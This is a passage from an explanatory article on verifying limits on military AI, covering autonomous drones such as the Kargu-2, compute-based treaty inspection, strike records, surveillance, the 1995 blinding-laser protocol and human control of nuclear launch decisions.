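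Investigating after an attack isn't much easier, because wreckage that identifies a drone's maker may not show whether a person or software decided to fire. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the drones as able to attack without a data link to an operator, but it didn't establish whether any of them had chosen a target alone. The manufacturer denied that they worked that way.

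States don't agree on what they would be looking for either. Even Americans use competing definitions of autonomous weapons, which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes. China has proposed restricting only weapons that meet several criteria, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. Hardly any army wants such a weapon, so China could support that ban without giving up much.

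A treaty could limit the largest training runs, and inspectors could check compliance because large data centers use a lot of electricity and are visible from space. Chips could also keep tamper-resistant records of how much computation they had done. Inspectors might then discover a secret frontier model before a state finished training it, but they wouldn't learn how the state used it afterwards, because running a model for a military unit takes far fewer chips than training it.

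Records of individual strikes would be more useful, and both Kelly's and Schiff's bills would require them. If a weapon stored its sensor data, its choice of target and the operator's actions in a form that nobody could secretly edit, a military court or a congressional committee could reconstruct what happened. Foreign governments would rarely see those records, so verification is more realistic inside a democracy than between rival states, provided someone outside the chain of command can demand the evidence.

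Domestic surveillance is the hardest case for international law because other countries have less reason to insist on inspections than they do with missiles, which threaten them. A government that secretly maps its own citizens' friendships threatens mostly those citizens. The main UN human rights treaty protects privacy, but the committee that monitors it can't search a computer or punish a state.

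### The ban on blinding lasers

Optimists have a good precedent in the same UN convention. In October 1995 its members adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing lasers that could do this, and a Chinese state company was advertising one for export. Armies seem to have obeyed the ban ever since, even though the protocol has no inspectors, and blinding lasers have never become a normal weapon of war.

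The 1995 protocol shows that a ban can work without verification, and that states negotiating by consensus can still agree on meaningful limits. It also stopped a weapon before it spread, which is unusual.

But governments gave up very little. The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people. Armies could keep weapons that dazzle people temporarily, as well as lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling enemy sensors, even if these sometimes injured someone's eyes. Generals had cheaper ways to disable enemy soldiers, and the thought of thousands of blind veterans returning home made blinding lasers unpopular.

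A breach would also be fairly easy to notice. Doctors can recognise laser burns on a retina, and survivors can describe what happened. If dozens of soldiers came back from the front with the same injury, their government would have strong evidence and a strong incentive to publish it.

Autonomous weapons differ on nearly all these points. Armies believe they will be very useful, and an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one. The 1995 ban is therefore weak evidence that a broad ban on autonomous weapons would hold. It is even weaker evidence about surveillance, because surveillance causes no wounds.

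It is better evidence for a narrow ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders have little to gain from giving up that decision, and many fear the consequences of a mistake. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither gave the other a way to verify this. The Senate committee's draft would put the American side of that understanding into law.
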